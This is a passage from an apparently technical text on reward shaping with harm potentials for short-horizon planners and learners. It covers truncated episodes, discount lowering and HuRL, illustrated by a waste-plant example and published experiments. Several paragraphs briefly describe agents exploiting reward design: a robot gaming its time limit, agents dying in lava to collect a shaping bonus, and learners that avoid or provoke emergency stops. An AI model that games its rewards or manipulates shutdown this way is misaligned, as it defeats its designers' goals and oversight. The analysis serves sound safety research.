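Path-dependent rewards can help even when the state is complete, if the planner makes errors before it reaches the end of its search. Sorg and colleagues examined three planners to find out where this happens. Full finite-horizon planning searches every action and every possible next state down to a fixed depth. Its only error comes from stopping too soon. Evaluating the last state (the leaf) with the optimal value function V* removes that error, so no reward function can do better than the best leaf evaluation.

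Most real problems have too many possible next states for a planner to consider them all. Sparse Sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng proposed in 1999, samples a fixed number C of next states for each action. Its estimates are noisy, and they tend to be too high because the planner picks the action with the highest estimate at each level.

The plant shows why a correct harm value cannot fix this. Suppose the liner under the waste is equally likely to tear or hold at the moment of dumping, and the next state records which. Dumping is then worth 5 − 2.95 = 2.05, less than treatment. A one-step planner that samples two next states will draw an intact liner both times a quarter of the time. It then values dumping at 5 and dumps, even though its harm value for the state it sampled is correct. A designer could prevent this mistake by charging 2.95 for dumping, whatever the planner samples.

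UCT, a planner that Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006, samples whole trajectories. It scores an action by the average return of the trajectories that used it, and divides its samples between actions that have scored well and actions it has seldom tried. The early trajectories contain poor moves, and their returns stay in the average. Sorg and colleagues call the resulting error "search control bias". In a planner that counts harm, this error could make a safe first action look dangerous because early trajectories followed it with harmful moves.

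### The Marble Maze experiments

Sorg and colleagues tested these predictions in random mazes on a 5 × 5 grid, with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent returned to the start whenever it reached the goal, which earned a reward of 1, or fell into a pit, which earned nothing. In the Sparse Sampling tests, each move had a 20% chance of carrying the agent sideways instead.

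The researchers used a method called policy gradient for reward design to learn the agent's reward instead of writing it by hand. The method starts with the task reward and adjusts the agent's reward in small steps that improve its score on the original task. One version could set a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state. Another could change only a potential, which made it equivalent to tuning a leaf evaluation. For comparison, the researchers also tried two other leaf evaluations, an ordinary value function that the agent learned and the exact V*.

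They ran Sparse Sampling with two sampled next states per action and depths of one to four, averaging over 100 trials. The unrestricted rewards beat the learned leaf evaluations at each depth and brought the agents close to optimal behaviour. Searching deeper helped agents that used only the task reward but hurt agents that used a leaf evaluation. Agents with the exact V* as their leaf evaluation did better at depth one than at depth three, because a deeper search adds sampling errors that a value at the end of the search cannot correct.

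For UCT, the researchers removed the random failures so that search control bias would be the main remaining error. The planner sampled 100 trajectories per decision, each up to 15 steps deep, and the results are averages over 50 trials. Leaf evaluations again worked better when the search went five steps deep rather than 15. At depth five, a tuned leaf evaluation also beat the exact V*.

These results support combining the harm potential with a short window, because a good end value helped less as the search grew longer. They also suggest that the true harm value may not be the best potential for a planner that samples. A designer could tune the potential to offset the planner's errors, but it would then no longer be an estimate of harm that anyone could check against actual outcomes. The mazes contained no delayed harm, so both points are inferences from a test of ordinary rewards.

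### A board game with two kinds of reward

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) repeated the comparison in Othello, a board game with an estimated 10²⁸ positions. A UCT agent learned to play black against a fixed UCT opponent whose only reward was the result of the game. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

Both kinds of reward used the same 64 features, one for each square: 1 for a black piece, −1 for a white piece and 0 for an empty square. The potential-based reward added the change in a weighted sum of these features. The other reward added the weighted sum for the new position without subtracting the sum for the old one, so its terms do not cancel and the total depends on all the positions along the way. Sorg kept the features the same so that any advantage would come from this dependence on the path and not from better information about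 the board.

The path-dependent reward had no advantage with a look-ahead of two moves, but at 16 moves it beat every leaf evaluation Sorg tried. At 32 moves, the best reward and the best leaf evaluation did not differ significantly. Sorg suggests that 100 sampled trajectories were too few for such a long search, and that the resulting bias overwhelmed both methods.

To compare agents trained against different opponents, he also had the two-move opponent play the 16-move agent with the path-dependent reward. That agent averaged about 0.94 points per game. A two-move agent with a leaf evaluation learned from self-play averaged 0.88 against the same opponent. The two agents differed in look-ahead as well as in reward, so the 0.06 gap does not measure the effect of path dependence alone.

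One of the leaf evaluations, which the agent learned as an ordinary value function, got worse as training continued at 16 and 32 moves. Sorg conjectures that it declined because that method targets V* without accounting for the planner's limitations. The rewards he tuned directly on the agent's results kept improving.

Sorg's path-dependent reward has the same form as the harm charge without the H(s) term. Omitting that term charged the plant five times for the same harm. The form worked in Othello because training set the weights by their effect on the agent's score. A designer who put an unadjusted harm value into it would charge the agent too much.

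### Planning when the state is hidden

The plant's operators may not know whether the liner has torn. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such cases. The agent cannot see the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It updates this belief after each observation.

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013) attached potentials to beliefs to help planners that could look only a few steps ahead. They tested this on RockSample, a standard problem in which an agent moves around a grid of rocks that may be good or bad. The agent can check a rock before deciding whether to sample it. A good sample earns 10, a bad one loses 10, and leaving the grid earns 10 and ends the task. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead tends to take the certain 10 for leaving and give up the larger total it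 could have earned from the rocks.

The researchers compared planning without shaping to planning with each of three potentials. TopBelief measured how certain the agent was about the rocks. ClosestDistance was higher when the agent was near a rock it was unsure about, because checks are more accurate at close range. NoExit prioritized becoming certain about all the rocks before leaving.

At the shortest look-aheads, all three potentials raised the total unshaped reward, and none did significantly worse than the unshaped planner at any length tested. NoExit gave by far the largest gain. It targeted the planner's mistake of acting early for an immediate reward when the resulting loss was too far off to count. The plant makes the same mistake when it dumps. In RockSample, however, the loss consists of rewards the agent never collects, and the researchers wrote NoExit by hand with that mistake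 in mind. The experiment therefore supports using an end value in a short search, but it doesn't test whether a learned estimate of harm would be good enough.

The choice of potential matters more when the state is hidden. One option Eck and colleagues describe is to average a potential over the states the agent thinks possible. If the potential measures harm, this would not reward the agent for gathering information. Suppose the plant has dumped its waste and estimates a 50% chance that the liner has torn, so the expected harm value in s_1 is 3.28. If it inspects the liner on the way to s_2, it learns that the harm value there is either 7.29 or 0. The average is 3.65, which discounts back to 3.28, so the inspection brings no shaping reward on average. Inspecting might still be worthwhile because the plant could repair a torn liner, but a short-sighted planner would account for this benefit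 only if the repair also fell inside its window.

In *Information Particle Filter Tree*, Fischer and Taş (2020) used potentials that reward the agent for inspection. They measured how much information a belief contains, mainly by its negative entropy, which is higher when probability is concentrated on fewer possibilities. They added this information reward to a planner for continuous problems, such as those in robotics, and represented each belief by a small set of sampled states. The reward greatly improved performance on problems where the agent had to gather information to act well.

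Fischer and Taş compared a discounted gain in information, γI(b') − I(b), with an undiscounted one, I(b') − I(b), where I is the information in a belief b. They included the discounted gain because Eck and colleagues had proved in 2016 that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged over an infinite horizon. The undiscounted gain has no such guarantee, but it more closely matches the intuitive idea of collecting information.

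Leaving out the discount would break the cancellation for a harm potential. The charge on each move would become H(s') − H(s), so the plant would incur 6.56 for dumping and then a little more on every step as the harm drew nearer. With c in the reward, dumping would be worth −1.56 over one step, −2.87 over three and −4.19 over eight, instead of −0.90 over each. The plant would still treat its waste. But if dumping earned 10, its true value would be 4.10, making it the better choice. A one-step planner would dump, but planners with windows of three and eight steps would overcount the harm and treat the waste.

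## Training episodes stopped by a time limit

The boundary term, γ^N Φ(s_N), helps a short-sighted planner because it brings later harm into the total. Researchers who train learners in episodes usually try to remove it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the term can change which policy is best, and that setting the potential to zero at the last state of every episode prevents this. Applying this rule to a harm potential also removes the penalty for later harm.

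### Two exits

In Grześ's example, an agent can leave a state by two exits, and either one ends the episode. Exit g_1 brings a reward of 0 and exit g_2 brings 100, so the agent should take g_2. A designer has given g_1 a potential of 1000, g_2 a potential of 10 and the starting state a potential of 0. The shaped rewards are

exit g_1: 0 + 1000γ

exit g_2: 100 + 10γ

The agent prefers the wrong exit when 990γ > 100, that is, when γ exceeds 10/99 (about 0.10). With γ = 0.9, the wrong exit earns 900 and the right one earns 109. If the process continued, the agent would lose the high potential on leaving g_1, but the episode stops there.

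The 1999 paper on policy invariance left the shaping reward undefined for actions taken in a goal state. That doesn't help here, since no agent acts in a goal state and the problem is the step into it. In his 2010 thesis, Grześ proposed giving that last step a shaping reward of zero. But the states just before the exits can also have unequal potentials, and the agent would then keep those potentials instead of the exits'.

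His 2017 remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state where the episode stops. The last step then gives a shaping reward of −Φ(s_{N−1}), which cancels the potential the agent has built up. Every episode's shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s_0), whichever exit the agent takes, and in the example the exits are again worth 0 and 100. An episode that passes through the same state without stopping there still uses that state's ordinary potential.

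### The charge disappears

Grześ applies the rule to any stop, including one after a fixed number of steps, and Müller and Kudenko extend it to training episodes cut short by a time limit. Suppose the waste plant trains in episodes of three steps, with c in its reward and an exact harm value. The table gives its rewards after dumping, first with the ordinary potential at s_3 and then with that potential set to zero, as in Grześ's rule. These figures and the other plant calculations below are derived from the definitions, not from an experiment.

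| Transition | Φ(s_3) = −8.10 | Φ(s_3) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| s_0 to s_1 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| s_1 to s_2 | 0 | 0 |
| s_2 to s_3 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Discounted total | −0.90 | 5 |

Treatment is worth 3, so the plant treats its waste in the first case and dumps it in the second. The 7.29 on the last step is worth 5.90 at the time of the decision, which equals the charge for dumping. Grześ notes more generally that when potentials fall during an episode, the shaping rewards before the end are negative, and a final potential of zero "neutralises" them.

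As designed, the rule restores the best policy for a three-step task. If the task really lasted three steps, the best policy would be dumping.

In longer episodes, the problem affects only the last few steps. Suppose a new batch of waste arrives at each step of a 100-step episode, and the plant looks three steps ahead and knows how much time is left. For the first 97 batches, its three-step window ends before the episode does, so it faces the full charge and treats the waste. For the last three, the window includes the end of the episode, where the potential is zero, so it dumps the waste. The simulated robot that learned to throw itself forward just before its time ran out exploited its time limit in a similar way.

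### What happens after the stop

Whether the potential should be zero depends on what happens to the waste after the episode stops. At a true end, no harm remains, so H is zero by definition and Grześ's rule gives the same value. At an artificial time limit, the waste is still in the ground and H(s_3) is still 8.10. Setting the potential to zero there assumes that the waste has vanished, so the designer should keep the estimate.

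A harm critic will not necessarily output zero at an episode's true end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a designer who learns a potential has to impose this condition explicitly. If the critic gave the state after treatment a harm value of 5, treatment would be charged 4.50 and be worth −1.50. Dumping is worth −0.90, so the plant would dump.

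Designers also need to check whether the harm ends when the learner's activity does. Suppose the plant can close one step after dumping, which ends the episode. The software reports a true end because the plant will earn no more rewards, but the waste will still reach people downstream. If the closed plant has a potential of zero, the plant recovers its whole charge on closing, so dumping and then closing is worth 5. The designer can either keep the closed plant's potential at −H or subtract the remaining harm from the reward on the closing step, but doing both would charge for the harm twice.

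Some time limits are part of the task. For example, a contractor might remove all the waste on a fixed date. The same buried waste then has a high harm value if the contractor arrives after the leak and none if the contractor arrives before it. Pardo and colleagues argue that in such tasks the agent's input should include the remaining time, because states that look identical can have different futures. When they added it for agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, the agents learned more reliably and performed better on several of the 19 simulated control tasks tested. A harm critic for such a task would need the remaining time as an input for the same reason.

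### Learning past an artificial limit

If the limit is only a training device, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding an estimate of what would have followed it. For an episode cut at time T, the value of a state at time t is

V(s) = expected value of G_{t:T} + γ^{T−t} V(s_T)

Here G_{t:T} is the return up to the cut and V(s_T) is the learner's estimate of the return from the last state onward. Using this estimate in place of the rewards after the cut is called bootstrapping. The added term has the same form as the boundary term, with the value of the last state in place of its potential. Keeping a harm potential at the time limit therefore accounts for estimated harm after the cut, just as bootstrapping accounts for all estimated reward after it.

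Experiments from 2017 show how much an agent can learn from very short episodes. In one, an agent started each episode at a random place on a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move reduced its reward by 1, and every episode ended after three steps at most. An agent that treated the time limit as a true end always went for the nearer goal, while an agent that used bootstrapping learned to go for the goal worth 50. In another experiment, a simulated one-legged robot trained with bootstrapping in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The third task was to push a cube to a series of targets. An agent trained with bootstrapping in episodes of 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target, did far better in tests of 1,000 steps than an agent trained without it.

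Pardo and colleagues note that bootstrapping needs reliable estimates, and that short episodes from a fixed start may never explore the whole environment. The plant's three-step episodes never reach the harm if they all begin at s_0. If random starting points let some begin at s_4, the learner encounters the harm, and bootstrapping can pass the estimate of that harm back to earlier states.

A more recent robotics paper, *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), describes what can go wrong when a learner treats a stop as a true end. An expert could trigger an emergency stop while a robot was acting. When the researchers marked these stops as true ends, the robot learned to avoid them even though no reward depended on doing so, and its success rate at the task collapsed. A robot whose episode ends loses all its later rewards, and this loss outweighed everything else. The researchers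 therefore treated the stops as truncations and kept the next state in the value update. With harm costs, the same mistake would give a learner that expected only costs from then on a reason to provoke the stop, because stopping would spare it those costs.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that shaping leaves the errors that drive learning unchanged if the learner's value estimates shift from V to V − Φ, where Φ is the potential. This holds exactly only if the potential is zero when an episode truly ends and the learner bootstraps correctly when a time limit stops it.

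This result is awkward for the plant, because bootstrapping with accurate values turns it into a full-horizon learner. If the reward includes c, the value of s_3 is −8.10 without shaping and 0 with it, so dumping stays at −0.90. If the reward leaves out c, the value of s_3 is 0 without shaping and 8.10 with it, because the refund is still to come, so dumping is worth 5 again.

Combining bootstrapping with Grześ's zero potential at the time limit would be worse still. The learner would receive 7.29 at the last step, and the value estimate for s_3 would not offset this because it is learned from episodes that continue past s_3, so dumping would be worth 5 even with c in the reward.

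### A reward for ending the episode

Setting the potential to zero is correct when an episode truly ends, but it has a side effect when potentials are negative, as harm potentials always are. The final step then earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is positive. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that the agent gets this reward at every kind of ending, including a fatal one.

The researchers measured the effect in LavaCrossing, a small grid world where a line of lava with one gap separates the agent from its goal. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. The researchers set it to zero at the goal and in the lava, but not when an episode reached the limit of 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discounted potential left over at that limit was at most about 4% of the potential's largest magnitude, which they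 considered tolerable. If episodes stopped after three steps, up to 97% would be left over.

With straight-line distance, an agent halfway to the goal received a reward of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. The shaping rewards over a whole episode add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, so lava is never the best choice for a learner that counts all the rewards in an episode, but an inexperienced learner has not yet learned this. The table gives the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps, for agents with a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 view.

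| Shaping | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 19% |
| Shortest-path distance | 29% | 43% |
| Straight-line distance | 53% | 58% |

The researchers treat these figures, which come from ten runs per condition, as exploratory. They also tried a potential closer to a harm potential, with an extra deduction from the straight-line potential on squares next to the lava. With the larger view, 56% of early episodes ended in lava, so the deduction did not reduce deaths. One likely reason is that an agent gets the deduction back when it steps from such a square into the lava. The gap was also in the same row as the lava, so the deduction could discourage the agent from taking the only safe way through.

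Unlike the two potentials, the proposed harm formula includes a penalty, −c, for the death itself. If death counts as a harm of 10 and the square beside the lava has a harm value of 4, the learner receives −10 + 4 = −6 for stepping into the lava. Without the penalty, it would receive 4.

Positive potentials have the opposite effect because they make −Φ(s) a penalty. For the Atari game Q\*Bert, *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* gives the agent this penalty when it jumps off the playing area and dies.

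A harm critic that overestimates harm everywhere would also make true ends more attractive to a short-horizon learner. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the effect of adding a constant to the potential of every state except true ends. Their result implies that if a critic overestimates harm by k, an episode with a true end gains γ^T k compared with one that stops at the time limit after T steps. This difference is 0.04k for 324 steps with γ = 0.99, and 0.73k for the plant's three-step episodes, where γ = 0.9. An overestimate of 5 would therefore give shutting down the plant a bonus of 3.65 over an equally harmless option that keeps it running.

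### Why 527 steps is too long

A designer can also keep the leftover potential from changing the best policy by making the episodes longer, until they meet the condition that gave 33 steps for the plant. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* also gives a stricter condition, which preserves the ranking of all policies. The length it requires depends on the smallest difference in value between any two policies that are not equally good. Because that difference can be tiny, the paper calls this condition very restrictive.

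Take γ = 0.99, a gap of 1 between the best policy and the second best, potentials between 0 and 100 and rewards between 0 and 1. The condition for preserving the best policy becomes

0.99^N × [100 + 1/(1 − 0.99)] < 1

The bracket equals 200, so N must exceed log 200 / −log 0.99, or about 527 steps. With a three-step episode, the left side is 194.

Even without a potential, the bracket would be 100 and the condition would require about 458 steps, because the rewards after the cut could also change which policy is best. The potential adds only 69 steps.

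The result is of little use to a short-horizon learner. With γ = 0.99, the first 527 steps carry 99.5% of the total discount weight. If the reward included c, a learner with a horizon that long would already account for nearly all the harm that affects its return, so it would not need a potential. If the reward left out c, meeting the condition would only guarantee that dumping stayed the plant's best policy.

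The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it also doesn't determine what happens below 527 steps. A designer has to use the harm values of the states where the plant's episodes stop to calculate whether a three-step charge works.

The paper has a more useful theorem for tasks that reward the agent for reaching a goal. If the goal has the highest potential, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach it before the time limit, even with short episodes. The researchers tested this in a maze of eight rooms with episodes of up to 70 steps. They left the final potential in place, and their agent learned faster than one using an earlier method that avoids the bias by training a second agent. A safe goal would have a harm potential of 0, the highest possible, so the theorem's condition on the goal's potential could hold for harm too. But the theorem does not cover a plant whose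 episode stops while its waste is still seeping.

### Repayment on the last step

Researchers who add exploration bonuses have a strong reason to remove any leftover, since an agent can explore so much that it neglects its task. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, derived a general condition for avoiding this. At every step t, the expected value of γ^{N−t} Φ_N − Φ_t must not depend on the agent's action at that step. Grześ's rule meets the condition by making the first term zero. Forbes and colleagues looked for solutions in which both terms depend on the agent's actions but the dependence cancels.

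Their repayment method leaves each bonus F_n as it is until the last step, where it replaces the bonus with

−Σ γ^{n+1−N} F_n, for n = 0 to N − 2

The negative powers of γ enlarge each later deduction so that, after discounting, it exactly cancels the earlier bonus. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later.

The deduction that cancels the bonuses is deliberately left until the last step. The agent takes a long time to learn that the bonuses are worth nothing overall, and they guide its exploration in the meantime. But a large deduction on the last step can also teach the agent that places it reaches late in an episode are bad, so a second version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus.

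Both versions were tested in a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus rewarded visits to less familiar positions. In the setting where the bonus most often changed the best policy, agents with the averaged version took 51 steps per episode on average after about 1.3 million training steps. Agents with the ordinary bonus took 62 after about 6.1 million. Agents with no bonus, or with repayment but no averaging, failed to converge and averaged about 635 steps.

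With a harm charge, the adjustment would add reward instead of removing it. The three-step plant loses 5.90 when it dumps. On the last step, the basic version would add back 5.90/0.9² = 7.29, the same amount as under Grześ's rule, and dumping would again be worth 5.

A designer could make things worse by treating the harm cost as one of the bonuses. In an eight-step episode, the plant would lose 10 when the harm occurred on the sixth step and receive 10/0.9² = 12.35 on the eighth. These cancel after discounting, so even a learner whose episode included the harm would have no incentive to prevent it. The −c term therefore has to stay outside any such conversion.

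A follow-up paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), extended the method to a larger family called Generalized Reward Matching. It proved that the family includes every potential-based shaping function that preserves the optimal policies. A charge that makes the three-step plant treat its waste changes the optimal policy of the three-step task, so that charge cannot come from this family.

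## Learners with a lowered discount factor

With a discount factor of 0.5, the plant's learner counts the harm of 10 as only 10 × 0.5⁵ = 0.31 when it decides. Dumping is then worth 4.69 and treatment 3, so the learner dumps.

A harm potential can correct this if the designer keeps the original discount factor inside the shaping term. Below, γ is the original factor (0.9 for the plant) and γ' is the lower factor the learner uses.

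### Two discount factors

Suppose the designer lowers the factor everywhere, including in the shaping term. Over the whole future, with bounded potentials, the shaping rewards add up to

Σ (γ')^t [γ'Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s_0)

Every potential after the first cancels, so the 1999 theorem now applies to the problem with a discount factor of 0.5, and the optimal policy for that problem is still to dump.

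If the shaping term keeps γ, the cancellation is incomplete:

Σ (γ')^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s_0) + (γ − γ') Σ (γ')^t Φ(s_{t+1})

The last term is a residue, and it does for this learner what the boundary term does for a planner with a fixed window. The boundary term uses the potential of one state, at the end of the window. The residue uses the potential of every state the learner enters, with weights that shrink at each step. After dumping, with γ − γ' = 0.4, it charges

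0.4 × (6.56 + 0.5 × 7.29 + 0.25 × 8.10 + 0.125 × 9 + 0.0625 × 10) = 5.59

The learner's own discounted harm adds 0.31, bringing the total to 5.90, which is the full charge at γ = 0.9. Dumping is again worth −0.90, and the learner treats its waste.

The two parts add up to 5.90 for any γ' from 0 to γ. With c in the reward and an exact harm value, the shaped reward is −0.90 on the step where the plant dumps and zero on every later step, so lowering the discount factor does not change the return from that step.

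H also depends on a discount factor. If the designer kept 0.9 in the shaping term but trained the harm critic with 0.5, the critic would give s_1 a harm value of 0.63 instead of 6.56. The residue would fall to 1.25, dumping would be worth 3.44, and the learner would dump. This would be harder to notice in a program with a single setting for the discount factor, because lowering it would shorten both the learner's horizon and the critic's forecast.

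### An early theorem on shaping and discounting

In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) trace the idea of pairing a potential with a lower discount factor to Theorem 5 in the appendix of Andrew Ng's 2003 dissertation. As they describe the theorem, a designer whose potential is close to the optimal value function V* can lower the discount factor without losing much optimality.

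According to the 1999 result, shaping changes the optimal value of each state from V* to V* − Φ. If Φ is close to V*, the shaped values are all close to zero, so a learner with a lowered discount factor should lose little by giving later rewards less weight.

A harm potential is close to V* only where harm makes up nearly all of the later return. That is true of the plant after dumping, since it has no more revenue to earn. If dumping also frees land worth 10, the learner makes the same mistake as the three-step planner, because it is charged 5.90 for the harm but values the land at only 0.31.

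### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turned the residue into a training method called HuRL. It takes a heuristic h(s), which is a prior guess of V*, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The learner trains on

reshaped reward = r + (1 − λ)γ × expected value of h(s')

learner's discount factor γ' = λγ

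Since (1 − λ)γ equals γ − γ', the amount added to each reward is exactly one term of the residue. With λ = 1, the learner faces the original problem. With λ = 0, it counts only the immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the next state, like a one-step planner with a leaf evaluation.

The training process repeats four steps:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm collects experience in the original environment, in trajectories long enough for the original γ.
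2. HuRL adds (γ − γ')h(s') to each recorded reward.
3. The algorithm trains on the altered rewards with the lower factor γ'.
4. HuRL raises λ for the next round, which lengthens the horizon and reduces the heuristic's influence.

For the plant, h would be −H and the reward would include −c. The table shows, for three designs, the rewards that a learner with γ' = 0.5 receives after dumping. All plant figures in this section are calculated from the definitions.

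| Transition | Shaping with γ' = 0.5 | Shaping with γ = 0.9 | HuRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_0 to s_1 | 1.72 | −0.90 | 2.38 |
| s_1 to s_2 | 2.92 | 0 | −2.92 |
| s_2 to s_3 | 3.24 | 0 | −3.24 |
| s_3 to s_4 | 3.60 | 0 | −3.60 |
| s_4 to s_5 | 4.00 | 0 | −4.00 |
| s_5 to s_6 | 0 | 0 | −10.00 |
| Total, discounted at 0.5 | 4.69 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

HuRL deducts only part of the harm value on each move and discounts later deductions more heavily. This avoids charging the plant repeatedly for the same harm, even though HuRL never adds H(s) back. The designer has to make both changes together, because a learner trained on HuRL's rewards with its discount factor still at 0.9 would be charged 19.03 for harm valued at 5.90.

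### Why not just shape and lower the discount?

The second and third designs in the table rank the actions in every state identically, because their rewards differ only by a potential-based term that uses γ', and this term cancels when actions in the same state are compared. Cheng and colleagues prove this in general.

"Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning" favors HuRL's form over shaping with a lower discount factor because HuRL keeps values on their original scale. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the heuristic lies between 0 and the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ), then values in the reshaped problem stay in that range too. Shaping with a lower discount factor does not guarantee this. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms are often sensitive to the scale of rewards and values, so a learner can train very differently under two designs that have the same optimal policy.

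The table shows a drawback of HuRL's form when the harm potential is exact. The plant receives its largest reward when it dumps, and most of the penalty arrives over the next five steps, so the learner still has to connect those losses to its decision to dump. Shaping with γ puts the full penalty on the dumping step, which was the original reason for using a harm potential.

Cheng and colleagues also warn that, with λ = 0, an algorithm that maximised only the shaped value of the starting state would learn a good first action but nothing about the states it reached later. A plant that inherited buried waste might never learn to dig it up. HuRL therefore needs an algorithm that learns good actions in all the states it visits, and Cheng and colleagues give Q-learning as an example.

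They also explain why shaping at the original discount factor may not speed up learning even when the heuristic is perfect. Greedy choices would then be optimal under the shaped rewards, but the algorithm would still explore as though the problem were long-term. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* similarly distinguishes proofs that shaping is safe from proofs that it helps, and finds only partial results of the second kind.

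### Regret and bias

A shorter horizon makes the problem easier to learn but may make it the wrong problem. Cheng and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Let V be the value of a policy in the original problem and W its value in the reshaped one, with an asterisk for the best policy. For any policy π,

V* − V^π = regret + bias

where the left side is the loss from the starting state. The regret is

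λ(W* − W^π) at the start + [(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)] × (W* − W^π) in the states π visits

and the bias is

(V* − W*) at the start + [γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)] × expected value of h(s') − W*(s')

The averages over visited states weight a state reached at step t in proportion to γ^t. More training can reduce the regret, which is zero for the best policy in the reshaped problem, but more training cannot remove the bias, which comes from replacing later values with the heuristic.

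The plant example shows a loss caused entirely by bias. With γ' = 0.5 and a heuristic of zero, the best policy in the reshaped problem is to dump the waste, so a fully trained learner has no regret in that problem but earns −0.90 instead of a possible 3. The first part of the bias is 3 − 4.69 = −1.69 and the second is 5.59, which add up to the loss of 3.90. With an exact harm potential, the learner treats the waste and both parts are zero.

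Cheng and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to the heuristic in every state changes neither regret nor bias. This does not establish their conclusion that only the relative ordering of states matters, because other changes also preserve the order. For example, if the harm critic's estimate is a quarter of the true harm in every state, it still ranks the states correctly, but the learner's total charge falls from 5.90 to 1.71. Dumping is then worth 3.29, so the learner dumps.

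The constant must also apply to terminal states, or overestimating harm will again reward the learner for ending the episode.

For other errors, the paper gives a worst-case limit. If the heuristic is within ε of V* in every state, after the best constant shift, the bias is at most

[(1 − γ')/(1 − γ)]² × ε

For the plant, the limit is 25ε, so an error of 0.1 could cause a loss of up to 2.5. At γ' = 0.8, the limit falls to 4ε. Keeping ε small is difficult because one badly judged state anywhere raises it.

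### A heuristic from a worse policy

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the choice of heuristic with a row of ten states. An agent starts in state 3 and moves left or right until it reaches either end. With γ = 0.9, the best policy always moves right, although this brings an early loss. Halving the discount factor to 0.45 with a heuristic of zero gives a short-sighted policy.

They then tried two other heuristics, the value function of the short-sighted policy and that of an agent that moved at random. With the first, HuRL failed to find the best policy at λ = 0.5, and the heuristic's flaws only stopped mattering as λ approached 1. Random movement earned even less from the starting state than the short-sighted policy did, but its values followed the same trend as V* along the row, and HuRL found the best policy with a λ of 0.5 or below.

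A harm critic may have the same problem, because its forecasts depend on the behaviour in its training data. If it learns from a policy that never repairs a torn liner, its forecast for a torn liner will not reflect what a repair could achieve. Data from varied behaviour could be more useful than data from a competent but short-sighted learner, even if that behaviour caused more harm on average.

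### Pessimism about value is a high estimate of harm

The bias formula penalises a heuristic that promises more than the learner can obtain. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues define an *improvable* heuristic. In every state, at least one action must satisfy

expected value of r + γh(s') ≥ h(s)

A heuristic is improvable if, in every state, the learner can find an action whose reward and next estimate are together worth at least the current estimate. The paper proves that an improvable heuristic never exceeds W*, whatever the value of λ, so the second part of the bias cannot be positive. The value function of any real policy is improvable, because following that policy achieves exactly the value the function assigns.

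For harm, substitute h = −H and r − c for the reward. If the plant's ordinary rewards are never negative, it is enough that some action in every state satisfies

expected value of c + γH(s') ≤ H(s)

The inequality reverses for harm, because a low estimate of value is a high estimate of harm, so it is safer for the critic to overestimate harm. A critic that estimates no harm in s_5 fails the test, since the next transition causes harm of 10. A heuristic of zero always passes when rewards are between 0 and 1, as in Cheng and colleagues' proofs, but it is not guaranteed to pass when the reward subtracts harm.

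If some rewards are negative, the designer must check the full condition. For example, the critic might give freshly dumped waste a harm value of zero because its forecast includes someone digging the waste up. If digging has a reward of -2, there may be no action that achieves a value of zero, and the estimate is then too optimistic even though the forecast of harm is correct.

Offline learning uses a fixed set of recorded data. Pessimistic algorithms for offline learning, which assign low values where the data give little support, can produce improvable heuristics. Under the paper's condition, the estimated value of an action must never exceed its reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. For harm, the estimate for an action must be at least the immediate harm plus the discounted estimate of later harm. A critic that meets this condition never underestimates the harm value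 of its reference policy, again assuming that ordinary rewards are not negative.

In search algorithms, an *admissible* heuristic never underestimates V*, so an admissible estimate of harm never exceeds the lowest harm achievable. Cheng and colleagues point out that pessimism reverses this rule, and that inadmissible estimates can be desirable for learning.

A pessimistic estimate can still be uninformative. A harm value of 100 in every state passes the test for the plant, because harm of at most 10 per step has a discounted total of at most 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. But it penalizes dumping and treatment equally, so the learner stays as short-sighted as before.

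With an improvable heuristic, the remaining bias is at most

(1 − λ)γ × expected value of Σ (λγ)^{t−1} [V*(s_t) − h(s_t)], for t = 1 onwards

where the states are those that the best policy visits. Overestimated harm is therefore costly on the best route and harmless elsewhere. The plant can tolerate any overestimate for buried waste. But suppose the critic wrongly reports a harm value of k for the plant after treatment, and the plant stays in that state for ever. With γ' = 0.5, treatment loses 0.8k. Once k exceeds 4.88, treatment is worth less than dumping, and the learner dumps.

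The critic's data must therefore cover the states that safe behaviour leads to. If a designer collected only examples of accidents, the critic might estimate harm accurately for accidents but overestimate it for the safe alternative.

### Simulated robots

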